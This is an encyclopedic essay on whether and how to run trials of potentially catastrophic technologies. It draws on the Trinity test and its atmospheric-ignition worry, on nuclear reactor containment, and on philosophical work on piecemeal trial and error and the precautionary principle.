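# Graduated experimentation with potentially catastrophic technologies: when is it rational to proceed?

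## What a graduated trial is, and the choice before the first atomic test

Graduated experimentation is the practice of introducing a powerful and poorly understood technology through a series of trials. In a *graduated trial*, people deliberately keep the use of the technology small or contained, and use the result to decide whether to try a larger one. Drug developers and aircraft makers routinely work this way, since a failed trial usually does little harm and they can learn from it. Deciding whether to proceed is harder when a trial might itself cause a *catastrophe*, a loss so large and lasting that those who suffer it cannot recover and try again, with human extinction as the extreme case.

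The physicists who designed the first atomic bomb ran into this problem during the Second World War, when some of them feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) describes this as the first such mechanism anyone considered seriously. The fear was groundless, but the physicists had to act before anyone had made the measurements to confirm this. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) draws lessons from the whole project for people developing later technologies, including synthetic biology and artificial intelligence.

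### Could the air burn?

The worry predates the laboratory at Los Alamos. In July 1942 a small group met at Berkeley to discuss bomb physics. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski among those present. The group was considering whether the heat of a fission bomb, which splits heavy nuclei, could make light nuclei fuse and produce a far larger explosion. Teller asked what the same heat would do to the air. Bethe recalled in a 1991 interview with Horgan (*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*) that J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to head Los Alamos, called it a terrible possibility and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe meanwhile did the calculations and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely".

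Fusion would spread through the air only if it released energy faster than radiation carried it away. Nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so they fuse only when they collide very fast, which requires a very high temperature. The feared reaction in air was between two nitrogen nuclei. If an explosion started such reactions, they would heat the surrounding air, which might then react too. But hot air also loses energy. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) explain in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that the fast nuclei pass energy to electrons, which emit it as X-rays, and the X-rays escape because air is transparent to them.

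Konopinski, Teller and their colleague Cloyd Marvin set out the full calculation in a classified 1946 report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. Where they did not know a quantity, they chose a value that exaggerated the danger. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they assumed that any two nuclei that touched would react, and that each reaction would yield 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the energy of the most productive reaction on their list. They then divided the rate of energy loss by the rate of energy gain at each temperature to get a "safety factor", which is above 1 when the burning dies out.

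The factor stayed above 1 at every temperature, though it fell as the temperature rose, to about 1.6 just beyond 10 MeV. The three physicists called this thin margin disquieting. But 10 MeV corresponds to more than 100 billion degrees, and a bomb heats the air to only a few million, according to Wiescher and Langanke. By the report's figures, a fission bomb would have to consume over a thousand tonnes of fissile material to heat a large enough body of air to that temperature. A large burning region would also lose more energy, because escaping X-rays take up energy from the hot electrons. With this effect included, a chain reaction in air is "impossible", according to the abstract reprinted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

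On their last page the three were less sure, and allowed a remote chance that the burning might take a more complicated form than the one they had analysed. They added that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might do worldwide damage through shock and radioactive contamination. They thought further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental basis.

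The report is dated a year after the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test of 16 July 1945 in New Mexico, but physicists already had a safety argument before the test. Bethe had made his estimate in 1942, and in the early days of Los Alamos physicists there calculated that even at 3 MeV, a temperature far above anything in a bomb, losses exceeded gains by a factor of 60. It is unclear how closely this earlier argument matched the 1946 version. The report's date has caused confusion. Jason Matheny, as director of the research centre CSET, wrote incorrectly that physicists performed the calculations only after the test, and *Forestalling atmospheric ignition* incorrectly puts the report six months before it.

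The physicists had no measured reaction rates, and without them, Wiescher and Langanke write, they could not deem ignition impossible. Teller conceded something similar in October 1945, when he wrote to Enrico Fermi that the risks had been greater at the first test because the conclusions then rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. Oak Ridge National Laboratory did not build an accelerator to measure how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse until the early 1950s. The measurements showed that they fuse less readily than the 1946 report had assumed.

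The *residual risk* is the chance of catastrophe that remains after all precautions and tests. In July 1945 it was almost entirely the chance that the safety argument contained a mistake.

### Three in a million

Only one number for this risk became famous, and its history is poor. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an article in *The American Weekly*, based on a conversation with Compton. By her account, Compton would have stopped the project if calculation had shown a chance of more than about three in a million that the explosion would vaporise the earth, and the calculated figure came out slightly lower. (The number has been unlucky even in quotation: the addendum to Horgan's interview gives it as one in three million.)

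Kent found it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a figure, since the 1946 report neither gives a probability nor provides a way to derive one. In 2000 Kent asked Bethe about it through an intermediary. Bethe thought Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". There is also some doubt about the interview. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* notes that many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's own 1956 memoir almost word for word. But Kent points out that Compton seems never to have corrected Buck, although he would have had every reason to if the interview had falsely accused him of gambling with the human race. Most likely, Compton did say something of the kind, but the figure was not based on any calculation.

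If so, Kent argues, the figure still shows that Compton considered an actual three-in-a-million risk of ending the world to be roughly the limit of what was tolerable for the sake of an Allied atomic bomb. The memoir points to a stricter rule. CounterPunch's *Trinity Bomb Test* (2025), quoting it by way of Ord's book *The Precipice*, reports that nobody must ever make the bombs without a "firm and reliable conclusion" that they could not explode the air or the sea. The first rule allows a known risk if it is small enough, whereas the second requires a finding of safety, which no figure can replace.

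In a reply from the 1970s, quoted by Inside Science, Bethe rejected the idea of putting a probability on ignition: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". He was right about the air, but his wording had been softer when there was less evidence. Time reported him telling a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", and Bethe (1946) called the public's concern "very well taken". Someone who has to decide before the measurements are in can say only "extremely unlikely", and must eventually ask how unlikely. Estimates for this explosion range from Bethe's zero to the 10 per cent that Matheny, citing "one account", attributes to Fermi. Bethe, though, remembered that Fermi did not believe ignition would happen and took bets on it to relieve the tension.

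A risk like this is usually weighed by its *expected value*, found by multiplying each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing all of them comes to about 7,000 expected deaths, before counting anyone who would have been born later. Kent uses the same arithmetic on later experiments, and argues that a society which would not accept a certain loss of that many lives should not accept the gamble either. A probability that anyone would ignore when crossing a road may therefore be large when everyone's life is at stake, though people disagree about how small a chance is small enough.

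### What the rehearsal could test

The Trinity team carried out a smaller trial first. On 7 May 1945 they stacked about 100 tons of conventional explosive on a 20-foot tower and set it off before dawn. Bainbridge (1976), the physicist who directed the work, writes in *Trinity* that the trial was meant to serve as a full dress rehearsal and to calibrate the instruments for blast and earth shock. The team placed many of the instruments at distances scaled down to suit the smaller explosion. They also threaded tubes of radioactive solution through the stack to imitate, at a low level of radioactivity, the products of a nuclear explosion.

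The rehearsal was worth the trouble because it exposed problems before the real test. Only two of the 47 flash bombs meant to mark the blast wave's arrival went off, because nobody had supplied enough batteries. Two cameras recorded nothing because nobody pressed the buttons. The roads were too dusty, there were too few vehicles, and equipment kept arriving until the last night. The team laid about 20 miles of blacktop and obtained more vehicles. Those involved agreed that the real test needed a date after which no new equipment could enter the area.

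The shot also corrected an estimate based on earlier, smaller explosions. The team had calculated that 10 per cent of the radioactivity would stay in the soil within 300 feet, but they found 2 per cent. The rest had gone up with the cloud. Simple scaling had left out the stronger updraught that a bigger charge makes. This was useful to know before the Trinity test in July, but it did not prevent surprises. Bainbridge records a most probable predicted yield for Trinity of 4,000 tons of TNT, with protection for people and structures up to 200,000 tons. The National Security Archive (2024) gives today's official figure as 21,000 tons. Radioactive fallout contaminated more than 1,100 square miles, and medical staff later discovered that the planners had overlooked people living nearby, including a couple and their grandson close to a canyon with high radiation.

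The rehearsal could not show whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, because it involved no nuclear explosive, and conventional explosive in any quantity comes nowhere near the temperatures at which nitrogen fuses. The team could not easily have tried a very small nuclear explosion either, since a fission bomb needs a critical mass of material to work, and the laboratory expected to have enough for one or two tests at most. They could test the parts separately but had to rely on theory for the whole, so their first test of the one danger that threatened everybody was a full-sized explosion.

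The rehearsal does not quite fit the definition of a graduated trial either. It was deliberately small, but its result changed how the team would run the July test, and nobody seems to have treated it as a reason for or against holding that test. Trinity itself fits better, as a trial for using the plutonium bomb in war. If the bomb had failed in the desert, the designers would have gone back to work, whereas a failure over Japan might have given the enemy the plutonium.

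### What kind of danger it was

Whether the air can burn is a *fixed danger*, an unknown fact that is the same in every trial. Whether the wind carries fallout over a town is a *fresh chance*, because the outcome can differ each time. Suppose the chance of disaster in the first test is three in a million. If it is a fresh chance, a thousand tests carry a total risk of about 0.3 per cent, and earlier harmless tests do not make the next one any safer. If it is a fixed danger, a thousand identical tests carry the same total risk as the first alone, because a harmless first test shows that the danger is absent from the rest.

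A safe test settles the question only for tests of the same kind. *Step risk* is the danger of moving to a new level of a technology, at any speed. According to Wiescher and Langanke, the worry that a test might ignite the air or water lasted through the whole testing programme, because each increase in energy reduced the estimated safety margin, and because underwater tests involved denser material with more hydrogen in it. Before the underwater test of 1946, the physicist Percy Bridgman wrote to Bethe that no human intellect could foresee what might happen so far into new territory. Trinity had shown that 21 kilotons did not ignite air, but inferring anything from that about water, or about a bomb a thousand times larger, required a theory.

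*State risk* is danger that accumulates with the time spent in a given situation. The Manhattan Project began under a state risk. Its founders believed that Germany might finish a bomb in any month before the Allies had one, so they thought speed worth some danger. But state risks can end, and Bunk's *How do you end up nervously joking about maybe ending the world?* points out that Germany had already surrendered by the day of the test, so the original reason for running the risk was gone. The war with Japan had not ended, and the test went ahead. Its success created a new state risk, because the danger of nuclear war accumulates for as long as nuclear weapons exist.

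### Refuse, adopt at once, or proceed in steps

A society facing a technology of this sort can refuse it, adopt it at once, or proceed in steps and learn from each. All three options were available in 1945. Compton's memoir describes a conditional refusal. The uranium bomb was adopted at once. According to the National Security Archive, Oppenheimer saw no need to test it because the laboratory had already tested its components. Its first full explosion was over Hiroshima. The plutonium bomb was developed in steps, although those steps did not address the danger that had frightened Compton.

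Some people who have thought about the general problem hold that small trials are the best way to find a danger while it is still small enough to survive. Others hold that no one may run a trial that could end in catastrophe, because a mistake would leave nobody to learn from it. Still others hold that a small chance of catastrophe can be worth accepting if enough people would die or go without the technology's benefits while a society waits.

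## The case for proceeding in small steps

People who favour small trials often draw on the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued in the 1940s against attempts to remake a whole society according to a plan. Nobody can foresee every effect of a reform, so reformers will make mistakes and need some way of finding them. If they change one institution at a time, they can compare the result with what they expected and correct what went wrong, but if they change everything together, they cannot tell which measure caused which result. Small reforms also do less damage when they fail. Popper could more or less take this for granted with social reform, but much of the argument for small trials of a dangerous technology depends on it being true of those trials too.

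### Trial without error

In April 1979, days after an accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a similar case for technology in *Trial Without Error*, a letter to the magazine American Scientist. Critics of nuclear power wanted a guarantee against error before any trial. Wildavsky thought that nothing new could meet this demand, and that the steam engine certainly could not have. Scientists learn by rejecting hypotheses, voters by throwing out bad governments, and engineers by watching early models break. With fewer trials, people have fewer mistakes to learn from, so more errors stay uncorrected.

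Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* (1988) builds its argument around two strategies. *Anticipation* means predicting dangers and preventing them before they do harm. *Resilience* means the ability to recover from dangers that nobody predicted. Wildavsky wanted both, but usually more resilience, for a reason already present in the letter. People can imagine endless disasters, but only a few will happen. A society that guards against all of them spends resources it will need when something else goes wrong. The cost also drives out small producers and leaves a few large organisations that all respond to trouble in the same way. Foreseen harms become rarer, but unforeseen ones are more likely to become catastrophes. Wildavsky therefore wanted energy to come from many different sources, and would have limited nuclear power if it had looked likely to dominate.

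Refusing a trial also leaves existing hazards in place. Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, quotes Wildavsky's view that the test for a new technology should be "net benefit" rather than "no harm". Nuclear power shows how much the choice of test can matter. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, estimates that the 1986 Chernobyl disaster caused about 35 deaths soon after the accident and about 4,000 later deaths from cancer. Pollution from American coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010 alone. On these figures, the United States could have replaced its coal plants with Chernobyl-type reactors, suffered three such disasters a year, and still had fewer deaths. The comparison works because both harms are limited, and even the worst reactor accident left nearly everybody alive to learn from it.

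Short accepts that people must take some risks to gain long-term safety, but thinks Wildavsky goes too far. Wildavsky reasoned that because society has grown safer even as new hazards appeared, the new technologies must have prevented more harm than they caused. But people live longer partly because governments monitored public health and looked for hazards, which is a form of anticipation.

### Keeping a choice correctable

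Small steps help only if people can still change course when they discover a problem. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in 1980 that they often cannot. A new technology is easy to change, but people do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, change has become slow and expensive. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 its makers could have altered almost anything about it, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution. By the time the pollution was obvious, too much else depended on the car.

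Collingridge, following Popper, held that people should assume they will be wrong and prefer decisions they can correct. He did not expect better forecasting to solve the dilemma of control. A mistake should come to light quickly and cheaply, do little damage while it lasts, and take little time or money to undo. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, explain that a system of many small units leaves more options open than one with a few large units. They add that a technology will be hard to correct if it takes a long time to build, comes in large units, needs a great deal of capital, or depends on special infrastructure. Collingridge found these features in nuclear power and the space shuttle, among other projects.

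Mistakes can also go unnoticed. Suppose electricity planners expect demand to grow and build extra power stations as a precaution. Consumers then use the extra power, so the mistaken forecast looks correct. Collingridge called this the hedging circle.

Croy objects that correctability costs money, and that Collingridge gives no way to decide how much to spend on it. Nobody in 1908 could have priced a system for monitoring air pollution. If the mistakes turn out to be rare or trivial, the money is wasted, and someone who denies that people can forecast harm can't know in advance whether this will happen. Croy would settle for making sure that some of the options under development are correctable. This seems right for ordinary technologies. But when a possible mistake is catastrophic, a society can know that correctability is worth a great deal without a precise forecast, provided somebody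 has noticed the possibility.

The dilemma is also milder than it sounds for many technologies. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that new machines often cause harm in familiar ways, such as burning fuel or releasing a known pollutant, so regulators can foresee the harm even without experience of the machine. Harm that arises in a new way is harder to foresee.

### Protection first, then trial and error

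In *Averting Catastrophe* (1988), the political scientists Morone and Woodhouse asked why dangerous civilian technologies had caused no catastrophe in the United States. They studied toxic chemicals, nuclear power, recombinant DNA research (which splices genes from one organism into another), damage to the ozone layer, and global warming. Their standard for a severe threat was thousands of deaths a year, far short of human extinction. They attributed the good record partly to luck and partly to harm that had yet to appear. But they also found that regulators had acted more sensibly than expected, and they assembled a system of five strategies from what the regulators did.

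The first step is to protect against the worst outcome, because people will make errors and some would be intolerable. A society can forbid the technology, restrict it, design it so that errors do not lead to accidents, contain accidents, or reduce the harm when containment fails. Morone and Woodhouse consider containment ideal where possible, because it removes the potential for catastrophe and still lets people use the technology.

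They advise erring on the side of caution when deciding how strong to make the protection. Nobody knows at the outset how bad or how likely the harm is, so designers should prepare for the worst case rather than the likely one. A cautious society also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the technology. The United States did this when it banned most aerosol sprays containing fluorocarbons on the basis of a theory about the ozone layer, before anyone had direct evidence of harm.

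Tests can reduce uncertainty before an accident happens. In the early 1950s engineers feared that boiling water would make a reactor unstable, so they let water boil in small experimental reactors. The reactors remained controllable, and the industry began to design plants that used boiling water. But a test like this can settle only a narrow question. Melting down a whole reactor on purpose, for example, would show only one of the many courses a meltdown can take.

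Regulators also have to learn from mishaps that occur despite the precautions. Morone and Woodhouse thought this was the least developed of the five strategies, because regulators mostly waited for errors instead of arranging in advance to notice them. Before the Three Mile Island accident, the American nuclear regulator received a report of a similar fault at the Davis-Besse reactor, but apparently lost track of it among thousands of other reports.

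The fifth strategy was to set priorities for research, because nobody could study everything at once. Americans were using more than 60,000 chemicals commercially, and laboratories had adequately tested only about 2,000 of them to see whether they cause cancer.

As regulators learn more, they relax precautions that prove unnecessary and strengthen those that prove too weak. Recombinant DNA research came closest to following this approach in full, while nuclear power began well but later ran into difficulty.

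### When reactors outgrew their containment

In 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission, the federal agency in charge of reactors, set up a safety committee under Edward Teller, who had raised the question of atmospheric ignition five years earlier. The committee's main precaution was to keep reactors away from people. When scientists at a laboratory near Schenectady, New York, wanted to build a large reactor about ten miles from the nearest heavily populated area, they offered to enclose it in a gas-tight steel sphere. The Commission accepted, and containment became a major part of civilian plants.

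By the late 1950s, regulators judged a nuclear plant by its *maximum credible accident*, the worst sequence of failures they thought could really happen. If the containment building could withstand that accident, regulators did not need to know everything that might go wrong inside. Engineers could make mistakes and learn from them while the building protected the public.

A containment building could protect the public only from a reactor of limited size. The largest reactor running in the early 1960s produced 200 megawatts. In 1963 utilities ordered three that were two to three times as powerful as any in operation. In 1965 they ordered seven that were three to five times as powerful, and in 1966 twenty-one that were six times as powerful. If one of these lost its coolant and the emergency cooling also failed, the core might melt through the reactor vessel and then through the floor of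 the containment building. Engineers proposed steel devices to catch the molten core, and double or triple shields. But nobody knew how a melted core would behave, and no single device could deal with every possibility.

In 1967 the Commission decided to rely mainly on preventing meltdowns, and it required larger emergency cooling systems and more backups. This greatly increased what regulators had to know, although the change looked like one of degree because designers had used such measures before. Regulators had needed to work out the worst effects of an accident when they could count on containment, but now they had to foresee every credible cause, and somebody could always think of another. A study in 1974 estimated that the labour needed to build a plant would rise from about 3.5 hours per kilowatt for reactors due in the early 1970s to 8.5 hours for those due in the early 1980s, and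 Morone and Woodhouse attribute part of the increase to safety changes. Meanwhile, research on melting cores stopped because regulators assumed plants would prevent meltdowns.

Experience could not settle the matter either. In 1982, regulators proposed that a reactor with 200 people living within a mile should have no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that killed one of them, and a smaller chance of a worse accident. According to Morone and Woodhouse, a hundred reactors would have to run for hundreds of years before their record could show that they met this safety goal.

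The accident at Three Mile Island tested the new policy. Maintenance workers accidentally shut off the water to one of the plant's cooling loops. A relief valve then stuck open while the instruments showed it as closed. The operators thought the reactor held too much water and turned off the emergency supply, and a large part of the core overheated and broke up. Nobody had foreseen this sequence. Engineers had concentrated on large pipe breaks, not on stuck valves and confused operators, so prevention failed much as its critics had feared. But the containment building trapped most of the radioactive material that escaped from the core, and the presidential commission on the accident expected the effect on physical health to be negligible.

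Supporters and opponents of nuclear power could both cite the accident, but the reactor orders of the 1960s matter more to the argument for small steps. Only three years separated the first reactors two to three times the old size from the first ones six times the old size, which was too short a time to learn much from running the intermediate ones. By taking several steps at once, the industry went past the size at which its main protection was known to work.

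### Errors that leave nobody to learn

Nobody can learn from a trial that kills everyone. Popper favored small steps partly because their failures are small, so it would be odd to cite him in support of a small step that might destroy the world. A bomb test in a desert is a single event in one place, but if it could ignite the atmosphere, its failure would not be small, so it is not piecemeal in Popper's sense.

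Wildavsky made an exception for such dangers, but not always the same one. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that if the slightest error could spread through a whole system, people would need to anticipate difficulties from which they could not recover. In *Searching for Safety*, by Short's account, Wildavsky preferred anticipation only where people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it. These rules conflict in the hard case, where a danger would be unrecoverable but is poorly understood. Wildavsky would presumably have replied that a society which guards against every such possibility will be too weak to survive the one it missed. That is a good reason to choose precautions carefully, but it does not make the trial any safer.

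Wildavsky's theory also requires parts that a society can survive losing. Under his "rule of sacrifice", a whole system stays safe because its parts take risks, as when some firms fail and the economy adapts. He acknowledged that backups work only if they do not fail together with the parts they replace, a caveat Short calls critical, but the atmosphere has no backup at all.

According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge thought society should avoid decisions it cannot take incrementally. The principle that recommends small steps for most technologies therefore rules out those that cannot be tried in small steps.

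Morone and Woodhouse argue that if an error could be catastrophic, people should first find a way to limit the damage and then proceed by trial and error. If results arrive too slowly, people should try several approaches at once, as the Manhattan Project did with methods of enriching uranium. But they admit that little is known about how to make decisions when an error would be catastrophic and no feedback is available. For these cases they suggest simulation, which pilots and reactor operators use to practise for emergencies. However, a simulator can include only what its builders know or assume, and the physicists' safety argument before Trinity had the same limitation.

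Early pesticides show the conditions under which trial and error works well. Farmers began using inorganic pesticides in the 1870s, and beekeepers soon noticed that their bees were dying. Entomologists put a net over a tree and its bees, sprayed the tree as usual, and found that a high percentage of the bees died. By the 1890s experts were advising farmers to wait until the trees had finished blossoming, and orchardists quickly did so. The case for small steps rests on errors being like this one in four respects:

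- The errors are small. Beekeepers could bear the loss of some bees, and nobody's survival depended on the outcome.
- People can see the errors and tell what caused them. This is harder when many things change together. If crime falls after a police force alters its patrols, the economy or even the weather may be responsible.
- The errors show up promptly. Persuasive evidence against the pesticide DDT took about 25 years to accumulate, and a cancer may appear 20 or 30 years after the exposure that caused it.
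- People can correct the errors. Farmers could simply spray later in the season, whereas contaminated groundwater can take centuries to recover.

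## The case for refusing trials that could end in catastrophe

A farmer whose spraying killed too many bees could spray later the next year. People who would forbid some trials are worried about mistakes that leave no chance to try again, and most of them appeal to some version of the *precautionary principle*. Under the best-known version, in the United Nations' Rio Declaration of 1992, states should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, considers this close to a truism, since no reasonable rule would demand full certainty before anyone acted on a serious threat.

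Stronger versions of the precautionary principle could stop a trial. *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (Buchak 2019) describes the strong version as requiring serious preventive measures whenever people cannot rule out serious harm. Had it governed the Trinity test, the burden would have been on the physicists to prove that the air could not burn. But people can hardly ever rule out serious harm completely, so defenders of the strong version have to explain which possible harms count.

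### Choosing the least bad worst case

*Maximin* is the simplest exact rule of this kind. A decision-maker chooses the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Suppose a trial might lead to cheap energy or to human extinction, while the worst result of refusing it is another century of expensive energy. Maximin recommends refusal whether the chance of extinction is one in two or one in a trillion. Because the rule ignores both probabilities and better outcomes, someone who always followed it would turn down a bet that was almost certain to win a million dollars and would otherwise lose one dollar.

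Gardiner (2006), in *A core precautionary principle*, defends maximin only under certain conditions, which come from the political philosopher John Rawls:

- The decision-makers have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes. If they had, ignoring them would waste information.
- They care little about anything they could gain beyond what the safe option guarantees.
- The other options could lead to outcomes that they cannot accept.

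Gardiner adds that the feared outcome must be realistic, since otherwise anyone could block anything by imagining a disaster. When all these conditions hold, the case for refusal is strong, because the possible gain is small, the possible loss is catastrophic, and nobody can calculate the odds.

Real trials that meet the conditions are harder to find. The Trinity physicists had no reliable probability for igniting the atmosphere, which was certainly an unacceptable outcome. But they cared a great deal about getting the bomb, and their calculations made it debatable whether ignition was still a realistic threat. The condition about gains is probably the most restrictive, because people seldom propose a dangerous trial for a small benefit. A defender can reply that any benefit is small next to extinction. That may be right, but someone who compares the sizes of the gain and the loss will also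 want to know how likely each is. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes Gardiner's claim that the conditions match people's intuitions about the clearest cases, and points instead to a few quite different precautionary practices in navigation.

In *Emerging Technologies, Extreme Uncertainty, and the Principle of Rational Precautionary Reasoning*, Beyleveld and Brownsword compare gains and losses directly. They consider regulators who can say only that the chance of harm lies somewhere between zero and one. They argue that such regulators act rationally by preventing the harm if they judge it worse than needlessly giving up the technology's benefits. Regulators who think losing the benefits would be worse can let the technology go ahead. When the harm is extinction, though, the comparison will nearly always favour refusal, so the decision depends heavily on which fears the regulators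 take seriously. Beyleveld and Brownsword think the kind of uncertainty determines whether a merely logical possibility of harm is enough to be taken seriously.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a prominent critic of the strong principle, proposed two narrower ones in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). When a harm would be irreversible and regulators know little about its size or likelihood, they should be willing to pay something to keep the ability to prevent it later. When a catastrophe is possible, they should take special precautions against the worst case. His reasons are partly practical, since people often underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe, and politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits long after they have left office. But Sunstein still takes the burdens of a precaution into account, so his version supports refusing a trial mainly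 when little would be lost by refusing.

### The arithmetic of ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, argue for a flat prohibition on risking *ruin*, which they define as a loss from which there is no recovery, like that of a gambler who has lost everything and cannot keep playing. If accepting a tiny risk of ruin is reasonable once, it is just as reasonable the next time, and a gambler who keeps accepting it will eventually be ruined.

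If each trial carries an independent chance *p* of ruin, the chance of surviving *n* trials is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. With a 0.1 per cent chance of ruin per trial, the chance of survival is about 37 per cent after 1,000 trials and below 1 per cent after 5,000. A smaller risk only delays this decline. At one in ten thousand, the figure Taleb and colleagues use as an illustration, the chance of survival falls to 37 per cent after 10,000 trials. They conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if the ruin were inevitable.

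They also argue that ruin is infinitely harmful. They measure harm by how much is destroyed and for how long, and ruin is total and permanent. Multiplying an infinite loss by any probability above zero gives an infinite expected loss, which no finite gain can outweigh.

Counting extinction as an infinite loss makes it impossible to compare options that all carry some chance of it. Each has the same infinite expected loss, so the calculation gives no reason to prefer a one-in-a-billion risk to a one-in-ten risk. The argument also assumes that gains are always finite, but by the same measure, a technology that protected humanity from asteroids for ever would have an infinite benefit.

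The prohibition covers only harm that could spread through a whole system. Taleb and colleagues regard small local mistakes as the normal source of progress, and they recommend barriers that keep failures local, much as Morone and Woodhouse did with containment. They would let governments decide about small amounts of nuclear power by comparing costs and benefits, since the damage would be far from global. They would severely limit genetically modified crops, which can breed with wild plants and spread irreversibly. Taleb and colleagues compare relying on biologists to judge this risk to consulting a carpenter about roulette. But whether a modified crop could cause ruin on a global scale is a question about biology, which the mathematics of ruin cannot answer.

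### Does the risk really compound?

The calculation above works only if each trial carries an independent risk. Russian roulette, another of Taleb and colleagues' comparisons, meets that condition if the player spins the cylinder before every shot. A fixed danger, such as ignition of the air, is more like a revolver that is either fully loaded or empty. If there is a 0.1 per cent chance that it is loaded, only the first shot carries any risk, and the chance of surviving all 1,000 shots is 99.9 per cent instead of 37 per cent.

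Many real dangers probably lie in between. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a technology is dangerous, and that if it is, each trial has a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. The first trial again carries a 0.1 per cent risk. But the total risk never exceeds 1 per cent, however many trials follow, and after 20 harmless trials the chance that the technology is dangerous has fallen to about 0.12 per cent. On these assumptions, many harmless trials show that the next one is safer than the first was, although, as Taleb and colleagues warn, they do not show that it is safe.

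Ruin also never becomes certain if the risk per trial shrinks quickly enough. If the first trial carried a 0.1 per cent risk and each later trial carried half the risk of the one before, the total risk would stay below 0.2 per cent however many trials were run.

The argument is stronger against a general policy of accepting such risks than against a single trial, because risks that each look acceptable alone can add up. Surviving trials of one technology doesn't show whether a different one is safe. A society that accepts an independent 0.1 per cent chance of extinction from each of 1,000 technologies has only a 37 per cent chance of surviving them all, even if each danger is a fixed property of the technology and not a new gamble at every trial. Moving to a much larger version of the same technology can also introduce a new risk, as the physicists feared when they took nuclear tests from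 the air to the sea.

### Steps that add up to a forbidden staircase

Most defenders of precaution do not want an absolute prohibition. They would accept a slightly higher risk of catastrophe for a large enough benefit, and they would ignore differences in risk too small to matter. Building on earlier work by the philosopher Martin Peterson, Stefánsson proved that these concessions are hard to reconcile with each other. The proof holds even without exact probabilities, as long as people can sometimes judge one outcome more likely than another.

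The first rule that Stefánsson examines concerns options that could lead to equally bad catastrophes, with a chance that is more than negligible. If one option makes the catastrophe sufficiently more likely, people must prefer the safer option, whatever benefits the riskier one offers. No decision rule can combine this with both of the following conditions:

- *Trade-offs.* A better chance of ordinary benefits can sometimes make up for an increase in the chance of catastrophe.
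- *Transitivity.* If C is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as A, then C is at least as good as A.

Suppose a research programme carries a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe, and the rule treats a difference of one percentage point as sufficient reason to prefer the safer option. The researchers propose to enlarge the programme in ten stages, each adding 0.1 percentage points of risk. Each stage also promises enough new medicines that the planner finds the larger programme at least as good as the previous one. By transitivity, the planner must also find the final programme at least as good as the original. But the risk is now 1.1 per cent, one point higher than at the start, so under the rule the planner must prefer the original. A plan for graduated trials can easily consist of acceptable steps that the rule forbids in combination.

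The general proof needs one technical assumption, which is that the chance of catastrophe could in principle be raised far enough to trigger the rule. Defenders of the rule can hardly object to this, since otherwise the rule would never apply.

A rule with a fixed threshold avoids the contradiction. It requires people to prefer any option whose risk of catastrophe is within the threshold to any option whose risk exceeds it. But it conflicts with a condition that Stefánsson calls sub-alternative dominance, which holds that if one plan is at least as good as another in every part, and the parts do not affect each other, then it is at least as good as a whole. Suppose the threshold is 1 per cent and a regulator is considering replacements for two farm chemicals. Each old chemical carries a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe. Each new one carries a 0.6 per cent chance but brings much larger harvests.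 Together the new chemicals carry a risk of about 1.2 per cent, so the rule requires the regulator to prefer the old pair to the new pair, even though the regulator finds each replacement worthwhile.

Stefánsson objects to this mostly on practical grounds. A regulator who followed the rule could not safely judge chemicals one at a time, and would have to consider together all the chemicals that anyone might ever submit for approval.

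### What defenders can give up

Defenders can reject trade-offs altogether. Taleb and colleagues already do, so the proof does not apply to them. The philosopher Thomas Boyer-Kassem argues that the value of avoiding a catastrophe may not be comparable with ordinary benefits at all. Stefánsson replies that some comparisons between two goods can be clear even without an exact rate of exchange. For example, a life with a great deal of pleasure and a little freedom is better than one with very little of either. Stefánsson also observes that most people happily support research on artificial intelligence, although it plausibly raises the chance of catastrophe, because they expect safer roads and better medical diagnoses. This shows that people make such trade-offs, but they could be wrong to do so.

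Defenders could also limit the principle to cases of complete ignorance, where nobody can say which outcomes are more likely, but Stefánsson thinks such cases almost never occur. For example, a planner considering whether to cool the earth by reflecting sunlight may have no exact figures but can still judge that this would make a warming catastrophe less likely and some unforeseen harm more likely. Partial ignorance does not remove every conflict either. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, proves similar results for people who cannot compare the likelihood of some events or the value of some outcomes. One result shows that a rule permitting either of two options whenever both are equally likely to be fatal conflicts with the idea that, other things being equal, an option is better if it makes a good outcome more likely. Stewart acknowledges that defenders could drop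 that part of the rule, but also proves a result for a version without it.

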